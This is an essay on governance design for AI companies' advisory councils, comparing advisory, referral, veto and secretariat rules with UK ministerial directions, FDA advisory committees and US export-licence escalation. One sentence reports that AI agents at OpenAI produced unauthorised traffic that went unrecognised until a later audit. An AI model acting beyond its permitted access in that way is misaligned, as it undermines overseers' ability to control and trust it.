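# When an Advisory Council Disagrees: Referral, Veto and Consultation in the Design of AI Governance Boards

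## What happens when an advisory council and a decision-maker disagree

An *advisory council* is a body with standing members whom a *decision-maker*, such as a minister, the head of an agency or the chief executive of a company, must or may consult before making a decision. Governments have long used such councils, and some AI companies have set up their own, which *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) calls ethics boards. Often the council and the decision-maker agree, or talk until they do. The hard case is when most of the council opposes a decision and neither side has changed its position after discussion.

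Suppose the chief executive of a company that develops AI models wants to release a new one. The company's nine-member advisory council reads the safety test results and votes 6 to 3 against release. The six think the testing is unfinished, and the three think it is good enough. The chief executive hears them out and still wants to release the model. What happens next depends on a rule that should have been written long before the vote, and there are four main options for that rule.

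### The same vote under four rules

If the council only advises, the chief executive may release the model the next morning despite its objection. A decision taken against the council's advice is an *override*, and it can carry a *duty to give reasons*, which requires her to explain in writing, usually in public, why she went ahead. The council's members have no further formal powers, but they can still act informally. Schuett and colleagues mention that a board can publish its view and that its members can resign, and that employees or shareholders may then put pressure on the company. How much effect this has depends on who is paying attention.

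Under a *referral* rule, the unresolved dispute goes to a *higher authority*, a person or body above or outside the chief executive with the power to settle it. In a company, the obvious candidate is the board of directors. The directors hear both sides and decide. They may well side with the chief executive, so the rule guarantees the six only a second hearing.

A *veto* is a power to block. The model stays unreleased unless the chief executive changes the plan enough to win over two of the six members who opposed it, which would leave five in favour and four against. A *suspensive veto* only delays the release for a fixed period, say sixty days. Schuett and colleagues also describe a contract under which the directors can override the ethics board if they reach the same majority that it did. After a 6 to 3 vote, that would take two thirds of the directors, which makes the veto close to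 a referral with a high voting threshold.

A *consultative secretariat* is a permanent staff who gather evidence, consult members between meetings and try to settle differences before anyone votes. In the example, the staff might have found out weeks ahead which tests the six wanted, and proposed that the chief executive release the model to a few hundred customers during testing. Perhaps eight of the nine would have accepted that. But if the six still object, the secretariat has no power to decide the matter, so the company still needs one of the other three rules.

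### Majorities, splits and lone dissenters

The 6 to 3 vote is a case of *majority disagreement*, in which more than half of the council's members oppose what the decision-maker has decided or proposes. With nine members, that takes five votes, however many members attend. Some boards count only the members present, so that, as Schuett and colleagues note, four votes make a majority when seven people attend. But four is less than half of nine, and a chief executive who faces four objectors and two absent members can fairly reply that she does not yet know what her council thinks. Abstentions raise the same difficulty.

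A *split council* is one whose members disagree among themselves, whatever the decision-maker thinks. People confuse this with majority disagreement because a 6 to 3 vote against the chief executive is an instance of both. But if the chief executive favours release, a 9 to 0 vote against it is majority disagreement without a split, while a 5 to 4 vote for it is a close split that gives the chief executive nothing to override.

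The remedies differ too. When a council is split, the doubt is about what its advice is, and its own voting rules can settle that. Majority disagreement raises the question of whose judgement prevails, and no voting rule inside the council can answer it. Directors who received every split vote would end up doing the council's work for it. (How much more a vote of 9 to 0 should count with them than a vote of 5 to 4 is a separate matter.)

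If eight members favour release and one does not, the council as a body agrees with the chief executive. The dissenter should still be able to put her reasons on the record, and she may need protection if she thinks the company is hiding something. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, uses the rocket launch as a model for giving a single objection more force. The launch team asks every station in turn, and one "no-go" holds the rocket. That makes good sense where each station watches something that nobody else is watching, but less sense where all nine council members have read the same test results and eight of them disagree with the ninth. The exception is a dissenter who is the only member with the relevant expertise. Even then, a duty to answer her in writing seems better than letting any member block a release.

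### Why a first objection is not enough

A first objection mostly serves to exchange information. The chief executive may not have known that a particular test worried the six council members, or they may not have known that the company ran it last week. A single exchange can clear up either problem. If the first hostile vote went straight to the directors, they would have to deal with many misunderstandings, and the council and the chief executive would have little reason to answer each other beforehand.

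A disagreement is *persistent* if it remains after that exchange. A workable test is for the council to object in writing, the chief executive to answer in writing, and the council to vote again after reading the answer. If new results bring the second vote to four against and five in favour, the dispute is over. If the vote is again six against and three in favour, more discussion will probably not help much, and someone else should decide.

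A similar problem comes up with outside evaluators who work within AI companies. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that it may be hard to define when a concern is "sufficiently serious or unresolved" to refer to an oversight body. A second vote can help show that a concern is unresolved, but not that it is serious, because a council can vote 6 to 3 twice on a minor matter. The rule therefore also has to limit the kinds of decision it covers.

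It is also a mistake to require too much discussion. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company might withhold information from its board, supply it late or bury it in long documents. If the council had to see everything it asked for before the second vote, the chief executive could postpone that vote by delaying the documents. A fixed date prevents this, but members will sometimes have to vote with incomplete information.

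### Five choices in every referral rule

A one-line rule sending serious disagreements to the company's board of directors would leave almost everything undecided. Whoever drafts a referral rule has to settle five questions.

1. What triggers the referral? The drafter must fix the size of the majority, the test of persistence and the kinds of decision covered. Small differences in wording count. Schuett and colleagues give 67% as an example of a higher majority that a board might require for certain decisions. Six of nine is 66.7%. So a rule that asked for "two thirds" would send the example to the directors, and a rule that asked for "67%" would not. They also warn that too high a threshold can bias a board towards inaction.

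2. Who receives it? For evaluators' concerns, Charnock and colleagues discuss a senior employee responsible for safety, an independent oversight body such as the board of directors, and a government body. In a quarrel with the chief executive the senior employee is a poor choice, since he probably works for her. Whoever the recipient is, the rule has to name them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, gave one developer 0% for its escalation procedures after incidents. In the same policy the graders found nothing more specific about who advises management on risk than "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and an "appropriate governance function". Six worried council members cannot send a letter to that address.

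3. Does the action stand still? A *standstill* is a rule that the disputed action may not begin, or must stop, while the referral is pending. Without one, the chief executive can release the model on Tuesday and the directors can meet on Friday to consider whether she should have. With one, every referral costs time, including those in which she was right all along. There is also a trap in the drafting. Suppose she wants to pause a training run and six members want it to continue. A standstill that froze "the decision" would keep the training going, which is presumably the reverse of what the drafters had in mind. It is safer to list the acts that must stop, such as training and release.

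4. How long may it take? Rosenbacke and colleagues want a concern to pass from a named senior person to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. If the limit is too short, the directors can do little more than skim the file. If it is too long, the delay settles the matter by itself, because a model that waits half a year may no longer be worth releasing.

5. What happens if nobody decides? The *default outcome* is what follows when the higher authority has not decided by the deadline, perhaps because the directors tied or never met. If the release then goes ahead, the chief executive gains from a slow board. If it stays blocked, the six do. The same choice arises in legislation. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticises a draft federal bill, promoted by the AI company Anthropic, under which a court order to halt the training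 of a model would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again. That default favours the company.

The standstill, the deadline and the default together determine how strong a referral is, so two companies that both claim to refer disputes upwards can give their councils very different powers. If there is a standstill but no deadline, the six council members can effectively veto a decision for as long as the directors put off ruling on it. If there is no standstill and silence counts as approval, referral adds a meeting but gives the members little more power than they would have as advisors.

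### Why frontier AI makes the question pressing

A *frontier AI decision* is a decision to train, use internally, release, pause or restart one of the most capable AI systems. Companies make these decisions largely on their own authority. For example, KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers voiced safety concerns. At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic also delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks and said it would wait 14 days before using newly trained models to research future ones.

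A council that meets once a quarter could miss both of those periods, and a referral that took three months would outlast them. The intervals may shrink further. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI that AI is already speeding up the companies' own development work. Governments are slower still. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a full day to greet another tree. Amodei is arguing about policy in general, but the comparison applies to any referral that ends at a ministry.

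Some of these decisions are also irreversible. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control over such decisions exists only if someone can step in before the consequences become permanent. The clearest case is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because the company cannot recall them once other people have copied them. If the company instead releases the model through its own servers, it can switch the model off later, though it cannot undo what users did in the meantime. The case for a standstill is therefore much stronger when the weights would be published, and the nine members would need to know which kind of release the chief executive is considering.

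Probably the most awkward problem for a council is that the company whose chief executive is deciding holds the test results, logs and incident reports. Charnock and colleagues observe that many of the events that ought to prompt a fresh review will be visible only inside the developer, so outsiders depend on the developer to report them. Public testing does not fill the gap. The small US government centre that assesses AI systems has stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026).

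Even with full access to information, a council may not recognise a problem promptly. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. Part-time council members would probably not have understood it sooner. When the six vote against release, they may be relying on an incomplete file that the chief executive's staff compiled, and the directors who hear the referral may have the same file. It is also possible that the chief executive is overriding the six because she has seen reassuring results that they have not.

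## The case for advice without power

If a council only advises, a chief executive can consult it, listen to six objections, disagree and release her model without breaking any rule. Many people in government think advice should work this way, and anyone who wants a stronger council has to answer their arguments.

### One person answers for the decision

It is much easier to hold someone responsible for a bad decision if one person made it. In British government, holding ministers responsible is a constitutional convention. *Ministerial accountability*, from the think tank the Institute for Government, explains that ministers must tell Parliament what is happening in their area and may have to apologise for failures or put them right. If something goes seriously wrong, people expect them to resign. An adviser who could block a minister would share the minister's power without being held accountable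 in these ways.

In the UK Government's *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026), a letter to all their colleagues, three senior ministers argued bluntly that advice should inform a decision but the choice belongs to "those elected and empowered to choose". They complained that consultation had become "an industry of dither and delay" that can reduce a policy to whatever everyone will tolerate. They were criticising formal consultation exercises, not standing councils, but the same reasoning applies to both.

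This argument fits a company less well than a government. A minister's claim to the last word rests on an election, and nobody elected the chief executive of an AI company. She answers to directors and shareholders, who may object more to a late release than to a risky one. Some identifiable person or body should still be responsible for each decision, but it need not be the chief executive. If the directors overrule her, they can answer for the result.

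### Advisers who can afford to be blunt

Defenders of purely advisory councils also think power would make the advice worse. If the nine members decided on release themselves, they would have to think about revenue, competitors and lawsuits as well as test results. The company would also have a strong reason to appoint people who vote its way. A member who only advises can say that the testing is unfinished and leave the release decision to somebody else.

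PoliticsHome's *The relationship between ministers and the civil service can be bumpy* gives the example of Matthew Rycroft, the official in charge of the UK's Home Office, who told his minister, Priti Patel, that there was little evidence that her scheme to send asylum seekers to Rwanda offered value for money. Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government stressed that Rycroft was only reporting a lack of evidence on value for money, not calling the scheme a bad policy. If Rycroft had held a veto, he could hardly have limited himself to that point, because withholding his approval would have stopped the scheme.

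But taking away an adviser's power does not by itself make her candid. Higgins (2016), in *Challenging ministers is still seen as damaging to a civil servant's career*, argued that senior officials still had too little incentive to challenge ministers over value for money. She was writing as an executive at the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament. According to the Institute for Government's *Permanent secretaries*, ministers' feedback counts towards the assessments officials receive from their bosses, which may be part of the reason. Security probably does more than powerlessness to make an adviser frank. A council member has that security if she serves a fixed term and the chief executive cannot dismiss her, but not if the chief executive can remove her at will.

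### Too many people who can say no

Paralysis is the complaint that company managers are most likely to make. Stanford Law School's essay *A Paralysis Prescription* criticizes a white paper in which an unnamed consultancy advised companies to set up at least seven committees or oversight structures for AI, including a governance committee, an ethics board, a technology assessment process and a "reputation response team". The essay objects that each one needs members, meetings and documents, and presumably has authority to delay or block a project.

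The essay has no data, but simple arithmetic shows the problem. Suppose a project needs approval from four bodies in turn, and each meets once a quarter on unrelated dates. The project waits half a quarter for each meeting on average, so it loses about six months even if nobody objects. If the bodies met monthly, it would lose about two. Suppose instead that seven bodies can each block a project and that each approves nine in ten. If their objections are unrelated, only 48% of projects survive all seven. Real objections overlap, so the true figure would be higher, but every extra body adds a chance of refusal.

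The extra scrutiny may not improve the review either. Members may assume that someone on another committee has read the file properly, so all seven committees approve a file that nobody has checked. The essay's last criticism is that companies then cite their committees as proof of diligence.

This is a good argument against letting many bodies block a decision, but a much weaker one against letting a single council do so, and it does not apply to a council that cannot block anything. A company that already has an internal safety committee, a committee of directors and outside evaluators should take it seriously before adding another veto. Even then, Stanford Law School's essay allows that deliberate friction may suit an organisation in healthcare or finance, provided it has thought about why it wants the friction. Releasing a frontier model seems closer to those cases than to buying ordinary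 office software.

Removing checks may also fail to cure slowness. In March 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, abolished the body that ran England's health service, blaming a "cottage industry of checkers and blockers". Keenan, Dunlop and colleagues (2026), in *Whitehall Monitor 2026*, thought such measures might give ministers more speed or control in limited areas, but expected them to treat only a narrow set of symptoms without a wider plan for reform.

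### How a British minister overrules an official

Someone who is free to ignore advice can still be required to explain herself. Britain has had a procedure for this, called the *ministerial direction*, since 1990. The adviser is one senior official rather than a council, but she is in much the same position as the six members, able to object to a decision but not to stop it.

1. The official who heads a department, its permanent secretary, usually also serves as its accounting officer. In that role she answers to the Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs, for how the department spends its money. She checks each significant proposal against four standards, which Prospect's *No minister* lists. *Regularity* means that the spending is within the department's legal powers and budget, and *propriety* that it meets high standards of public conduct. *Value for money* means that no alternative,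 including doing nothing, would be cheaper and better. *Feasibility* means that the department can carry out the plan accurately, sustainably and on time. For the government's major projects, guidance from HM Treasury (2023) has made a formal assessment mandatory since April 2017.

2. If the proposal fails a test, she takes the problem to the minister and they try to solve it. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, described this stage to Civil Service World as "a long period of vigorous argument".

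3. If the minister still wants to go ahead, the official asks for a written order.

4. The minister signs the order. The official must then carry out the decision, but the minister now answers for whether the money achieves its purpose.

5. The department informs the National Audit Office, which tells the Public Accounts Committee, and the committee can investigate. According to the government's own collection, *Ministerial Directions*, there has been a presumption since 2011 that departments publish the letters. If a matter has to stay confidential, the official sends them to the chairs of the Public Accounts Committee and of the committee that oversees her department. She must also say why she wants secrecy and when she expects it to end, as the government told a questioner in Parallel Parliament.

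This procedure includes no referral. It imposes no standstill, so the department can spend the money as soon as the minister has signed, and nobody outside the department rules on who was right.

The exchange over OneWeb, a bankrupt satellite company, shows what the letters can contain. The government wanted to join a $500 million bid for it. Prospect quotes the acting permanent secretary of the business department, who accepted that there might be a commercial case but could not call the purchase value for money because the government could lose its whole investment. Alok Sharma, the business secretary, ordered it anyway. The public can now read the official's warning and see that Sharma was responsible for the decision.

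### How often ministers do it

Directions have been rare for most of the procedure's history. The early figures below come from a Treasury minister's written answer in Hansard (2000). The figures from 2010 onwards are the Institute for Government's, as reported by Freeguard (2015), in *Firm direction*, and by Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds*.

| Period | Directions |
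|---|---|
| 1990 to 1994 | 1, 2, 4, 1, 0 |
| 1995 to 1999 | 5, 0, 2, 5, 5 |
| 2000, to July | 1 |
| May 2010 to December 2014 | 0 |
| 2015, to the end of June | 6 |
| 2018 | 7 |
| 2019 | 5 |
| 2020 | 19 |

The jump in 2020 was mostly due to the pandemic. *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit* (Durrant, 2021) attributes 14 of the 19 directions to Covid-19, including emergency support for transport and for struggling businesses. Some directions are hardly disagreements. Several in 2020 let departments exceed their spending limits in an emergency. Before Britain left the European Union, the Treasury told officials to seek directions for preparatory spending that might lack legislative approval, according to Civil Service World's *Perm secs told to seek ministerial directions to provide ‘statutory cover’*. The procedure is still in use. In February 2026 the Cabinet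 Office published a direction from the prime minister on the departure terms of the country's most senior civil servant (*Cabinet Secretary*, 2026).

### What became of the disputed projects

Some officials' objections soon looked justified. In June 2015 Richard Heaton, then permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office, objected on value-for-money grounds to a payment to Kids Company, a children's charity. He received a direction on 29 June. Within weeks, Freeguard reported that the charity might be about to close. London's Garden Bridge, which also went ahead by direction, was never built.

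In 2020 Prime Minister Boris Johnson ordered an official not to settle an unfair dismissal claim by Sonia Khan, a former adviser. The government settled the claim that December for a five-figure sum. According to Prospect, an earlier settlement would probably have cost less.

Other cases are harder to judge. During the 2008 financial crisis Alistair Darling, the chancellor, directed the Treasury to guarantee British savings in Icelandic banks. Durrant thinks this was politically right, even if the Treasury saw better uses for the money. He also defends the rapid support for businesses and households early in the pandemic, when officials had no time to design good schemes. A direction records that a decision failed one of four tests, but a minister may reasonably have other priorities.

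These are the cases that people remember, so we can't tell from them how often officials are right. Finding out would require comparing the directed projects with similar ones that nobody objected to.

The projects that never produced a direction are perhaps more revealing. The National Audit Office's *Accountability to Parliament for taxpayers’ money* (2016) concluded that officials were not using the power effectively. It named several projects that had gone ahead without a direction despite clear concerns about value for money. One was FiReControl, a scheme to merge the control rooms of fire services, which by the National Audit Office's figures had cost £635 million when the government cancelled it. Another was the health service's national IT programme, which Prospect puts at £10 billion. The Public Accounts Committee agreed, in WiredGov's *New measures needed to safeguard scrutiny of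 public spending*, that directions were "few and far between" even where officials had doubts. The absence of directions in a given year may therefore mean that ministers listened or that officials kept quiet.

### Do published reasons cost anything?

A sceptic will say that a duty to give reasons only requires the minister to write a letter. Prospect observes that ministers rarely suffer for giving a direction, even one they should not have given, while asking for one can limit an official's career. According to a collection of worked examples also titled *Ministerial Directions*, officials draft the letter, so it may take the minister little effort. It can also appear late, as with the Khan direction, which took nine months to become public.

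Directions may also become politically easier to issue as they multiply. Durrant worries that when there are many of them, Parliament and the press will look less closely at each one. His worry seems justified in Northern Ireland, which has its own version of the procedure. The Northern Ireland Audit Office counted 69 directions between January 2020 and October 2022, covering £1.9 billion of budgeted spending. Most resulted from the pandemic. A public accounts committee had yet to scrutinise 14 of the 69.

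The reply is that most of the effect comes before anyone writes the letter. Neither side wants a public quarrel, so an official who mentions a direction may get the plan changed, in which case no direction is counted. This is plausible but nearly impossible to check, because nobody records the bad ideas that ministers drop. The National Audit Office accepted that such conversations could have an "invisible" good influence, but still judged that the power was not working well.

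On balance, the British record suggests that published reasons do some good, but that the procedure loses much of their value by relying on one official to ask for them. A company could make publication automatic instead. In the example, the release could still go ahead, but the 6 to 3 vote could oblige the chief executive to publish her reasons within, say, seven days. No member would then have to risk their position by demanding them. If some of the test results were too dangerous to publish, the chief executive could give the full version to named directors, much as confidential directions go to committee chairs.

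### How often the FDA follows its committees

Defenders of advice without power can also point out that decision-makers usually take the advice. The best figures come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug. It can put a question to an advisory committee, made up mostly of outside medical and scientific experts, which normally votes in public but cannot bind the agency.

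*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015. Of these, 271 concerned the first approval of a product, 78 a new use for an approved one and 27 a safety measure, according to RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*. The FDA acted against the committee's recommendation 22% of the time. In three quarters of those disagreements it was stricter than its advisers, for example by withholding an approval they had favoured. It was also more likely to disagree with a committee whose members were divided.

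Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's action matched the committee's vote in 262 of the 298 cases they could compare, or 88%. But when the FDA disagreed about a new drug, it was usually more lenient than its committee, which looks like the opposite of the earlier result.

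The contradiction between the two studies mostly disappears when their results are compared over the same period. Zhang and her colleagues followed each vote for one year. Daval and colleagues report agreement on new drugs both after one year and at the end of November 2022. Their later count excludes eight votes that a second committee vote had replaced.

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA agreed after one year | FDA agreed by November 2022 |
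|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

After one year there were 30 disagreements. In 22 of them the agency had not approved a drug that the committee supported, and in 8 it had approved one that the committee opposed. The agency was therefore stricter than the committee in 73% of disagreements, almost exactly the earlier proportion. By November 2022 it had approved most of the delayed drugs, as well as 20 that a committee had voted against. Only five drugs with a favourable vote were still unapproved.

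Many of those 20 approvals were not really overrides. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one, long enough for new evidence to arrive. But in some cases the agency plainly did override its committees. It approved the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib after the committees had voted to wait for the results of further trials, and before those results came in. It also approved aducanumab, for Alzheimer's disease, after a nearly unanimous vote against, and RAPS lists eteplirsen in 2016 among the other approvals that followed a negative vote.

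### Why agreement is not influence

If the FDA's staff had made the same 298 decisions without consulting anybody, a competent committee that read the same trial data would still have agreed with most of them, and the agreement rate might well have been 88%. Daval and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that the advisers may persuade the agency or only predict its decision, or that the agency may set up meetings to get the answer it wants.

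The FDA can influence its panels' advice through the wording of its questions, which varies a good deal from one meeting to the next. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the agency also adds temporary voting members for particular meetings. There are good reasons to do this, such as needing a heart specialist to review a heart drug, and neither practice shows that the agency rigs its panels. But because the agency can shape the advice it receives, a high rate of agreement with its panels is weak evidence that they influence its decisions.

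A better test would compare the final decision with what the decision-maker intended before the vote. A chief executive could give the company secretary her provisional decision in a sealed envelope before the nine members met. After a few years the company would know how often the council had changed her mind.

The agency's greatest freedom is to decide whether to consult a committee at all. Daval and colleagues counted 50 committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, while agreement between the agency and its committees stayed fairly steady. According to RAPS, 59% of the new drugs that the FDA approved in 2011 had gone before a committee, compared with 6% in 2021. Cost and the pandemic may explain some of the decline. But the agency also seldom went back to a committee before it approved a drug that the committee had opposed. A literature review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions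 beyond clinical trial evidence*, interprets this as a way to manage the risk to the agency's reputation. The counts stop in 2021, so they don't show how the agency treats its committees now.

British ministers want similar freedom. In their 2026 letter they proposed to repeal consultation requirements except in particular cases. The freedom not to consult seriously weakens the case for advice without power, because someone who need not follow advice can often avoid asking for it too. If the chief executive chooses which releases go to the council, she can always follow its advice by never asking about releases it would oppose.

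## The case for referral to a higher authority

A duty to give reasons makes an override public but leaves the decision with the chief executive. Under a referral rule, the company's directors decide persistent disagreements instead.

### What referral adds to advice

Under such a rule the council still cannot run the company. The six members who oppose the release can require the directors to review it, but they cannot order more tests or choose another launch date. This largely addresses the concern about accountability, because the directors make the final decision.

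If the council only advises, the chief executive can thank the six for their letter and ignore it. With a referral and a standstill, people who can overrule her read the letter before she acts. They can usually dismiss her too, so she has good reason to settle with the council first.

Referral also takes little of the directors' time. Suppose the council considers 40 decisions a year and opposes six, and the chief executive's written answers resolve four of those disputes. The directors then hear the remaining two, with both sides' arguments already in writing. If the directors had to approve all 40 decisions, they would probably skim most of them.

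This case is attractive, but it depends on disputes reaching the directors in time and on the directors' ruling having some effect, both of which governments have found hard to arrange.

### How a disputed export licence climbs

The fullest working example of referral is probably the American system of export licensing. Companies in the United States need a licence to export many goods with possible military uses, including advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Department of Commerce grants these licences through its Bureau of Industry and Security, and the departments of State, Defense and Energy can review any application. Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls* (Clinton, 1995), sets out what happens when the departments disagree. Section 750.4 of the export regulations, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*,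 gives the procedure as it stood in March 2026.

The reviewing departments are in much the same position as council members because they advise on a decision that Commerce makes, although they are rivals within one government rather than independent advisers.

Suppose an American manufacturer applies to sell etching machines to a chip factory in China. Commerce, State and Energy favour the sale, and Defense opposes it.

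1. *Review by the departments.* Commerce has nine days to check the application and send it to the other departments, which have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. Defense recommends refusal and must cite the law and the regulation it relies on. If it sent nothing within 30 days, Commerce could assume that it had no objection.

2. *The Operating Committee.* Because the departments disagree, the case goes automatically to this committee of civil servants from all four. The manufacturer can attend to give information. For most goods the committee does not vote. Its chair, a Commerce employee, considers the recommendations and decides alone within 14 days. In this case she approves the sale.

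3. *The Advisory Committee on Export Policy.* Defense has five days to appeal. The appeal must be in writing, state its legal basis and come from an official whom the Senate has confirmed, or someone acting in such a post. Assistant secretaries from the four departments then decide by majority vote within 11 days. Suppose they approve the sale by 3 to 1.

4. *The Export Administration Review Board.* Defense has another five days, but the appeal must now come from the Secretary of Defense. The board consists of the heads of the four departments, with the Secretary of Commerce in the chair, and it has 11 days to decide by majority vote. It also approves the sale by 3 to 1.

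5. *The President.* The Secretary of Defense has a last five days to write to the President, who decides alone. The order sets him no deadline.

If nobody appeals in time, the latest decision is final. The time limits add up to 90 days, which is also the order's limit for resolving an application or referring it to the President. Time spent on some steps, such as checking the buyer or questioning the applicant, does not count. The machines stay in the United States throughout. The order needs no standstill clause because exporting them without a licence is already illegal.

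Defense lost every vote in this example and still took the case to the President. The equivalent here would be to let any one of the nine council members call in the directors. Such a rule suits departments that each watch for something different. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the Operating Committee from 2015 to 2021, explains in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee* that Defense looks mainly at military uses, Energy at nuclear ones and State at foreign policy.

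The system also needs a rule for ties. Clinton's order gave a fifth vote to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, but the State Department absorbed that agency in 1999, leaving four departments that can split 2 to 2. Kim explains that if the Advisory Committee ties over a licence, the Operating Committee chair's decision stands. The rule is different for the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies generally cannot supply without a licence. Under the rules reproduced by CustomsMobile, a dispute over the list that has no majority by the deadline moves up to the next, more senior level.

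### How many disputes reach each level

Very few applications reach the higher levels of review. The figures below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FY 2022 Annual Report* and its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| | Fiscal year 2022 | Fiscal year 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications processed | 40,765 | 37,943 |
| Cases at the Operating Committee | 446 (1.1% of applications) | 614 (1.6%) |
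| Cases that rose to the Advisory Committee | 33 (7.4% of Operating Committee cases) | 45 (7.3%) |

In 2023, the assistant secretaries saw about one application in 840, or fewer than one a week. The two reports give no count for the Review Board or the President, but Kim says cases rarely reach the board. The bureau's main report for 2025 gives no figures for escalated cases.

A case comes to the committee only if the departments disagree, yet according to Kim, the vast majority of the chair's decisions in the years before she wrote matched a unanimous recommendation. This supports the claim that a higher authority need see only contested cases, and it is consistent with discussion settling most disputes. But Kim ran the committee, so she may view it favorably, and a department may accept a decision either because it was persuaded or because an appeal looked hopeless. AJOT's *Key Republican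 Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs* describes a congressional report that raised the five-day turnaround as a problem for departments wanting to escalate.

Unclear rules seem to produce more disputes. The Operating Committee's caseload grew by 38% between the two years, while applications fell by 7%. Kim had already described how new restrictions on Huawei and other Chinese companies left grey areas that the departments then argued over. In January 2024 Eileen Albanese, a senior official at the bureau, said that the other departments had needed time to digest complicated newer controls on chips, and that the resulting disagreements were delaying licences, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fixing Chip Licensing Delays, Not Approving ‘Many’ Huawei Applications, Official Says* (2024).

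The Advisory Committee is most useful in hard cases. Kim says that it concentrates on those where the rules are unclear or reasonable people differ, and that its decisions guide the Operating Committee in similar cases later. A company's directors could set precedents in the same way. If they ruled that a certain kind of unfinished test must delay a release, the chief executive and the council would not have to argue about it again.

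### The quarrel over the chair

The strangest feature of this system is that the chair who settles the first round of a dispute with Commerce is a Commerce employee. Kim defends this on the grounds that the chair's job is to be neutral, and that civil servants at this level are supposed to apply existing rules to the facts, much as a judge would. In her view, a department that dislikes the result should try to change the rules. She also thinks the arrangement stops any one department from dominating.

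Many members of Congress disagreed. In the Congressional Record's *Review of Interagency Dispute Resolution Process* (2024), Representative Rich McCormick complained that the chair usually ruled for Commerce. He proposed that the committee decide by majority vote on exports to China and other countries under an American arms embargo, with the chair deciding only if there was no majority.

McCormick got his main statistic wrong when he told the House that the chair had ignored everybody else's objections "60 percent of the time". *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach* makes clear that the figure refers to a 60% increase in decisions without consensus over fiscal years 2017 to 2019. He also said, more tellingly, that in more than 10% of cases the chair appeared to have taken a position that only one other committee member supported.

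The House passed the bill in March 2024, but two years later the regulations still let the chair decide. Others would give Commerce's leaders more control. Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, called for the head of the bureau to take the lead in resolving these disputes before they went any higher, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025).

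Kim's argument is reasonable for the first round, because the losing department can appeal. But Commerce also chairs the Advisory Committee and the Review Board, and the other members are more senior people from the same departments. They will often rely on the same staff and repeat the same positions. The President is the only decision-maker who is not part of the dispute. A company would have a similar problem if its chief executive also chaired the board of directors, unless she had to leave the room when the board considered referrals.

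### When nobody decides

The deadlines are looser in practice than they look. The regulation gives the Operating Committee's chair 14 days to decide, while the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)* page says decisions come within 14 days "on average". The bureau took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal year 2023 and 62 days in calendar 2025. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* notes that 62 days is well below the 90-day limit. But that average covers about 30,500 applications, most of them presumably routine, so some may have taken much longer.

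There seem to have been many delays in export licensing. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reported that officials suspended all licence processing for months in early 2025. In August 2026 Sean Stein, who leads a council of American companies that trade with China, said that some cases had waited more than a year. He is lobbying for faster licences, so his account may be biased. But WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026) also quotes one current and two former employees of the Commerce Department bureau that handles the licences, who said that its head, Jeffrey Kessler, was screening every application himself because he feared a wrong decision.

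The appeals procedure is little help here, because each appeal starts from a decision. If Commerce never sends an application to the other departments, they have nothing to oppose. Clinton's order requires every application to be resolved or sent to the President within 90 days, but it makes nobody responsible for sending him the late ones. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

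A chief executive could use the same gap. If six council members want her to stop a training run, she can let it continue and say she is thinking about it instead of refusing. A referral rule should therefore count a failure to answer by a fixed date as a refusal.

Even a decision by the highest authority may not settle a dispute. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled curbs on sales of Nvidia's chips to China although President Trump had approved action three times. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, reported that Commerce issued a rule to close an AI chip loophole five days later. This may not have been the measure Lutnick had reportedly stalled. The dispute was also about a new policy, while the appeals procedure deals with individual licences.

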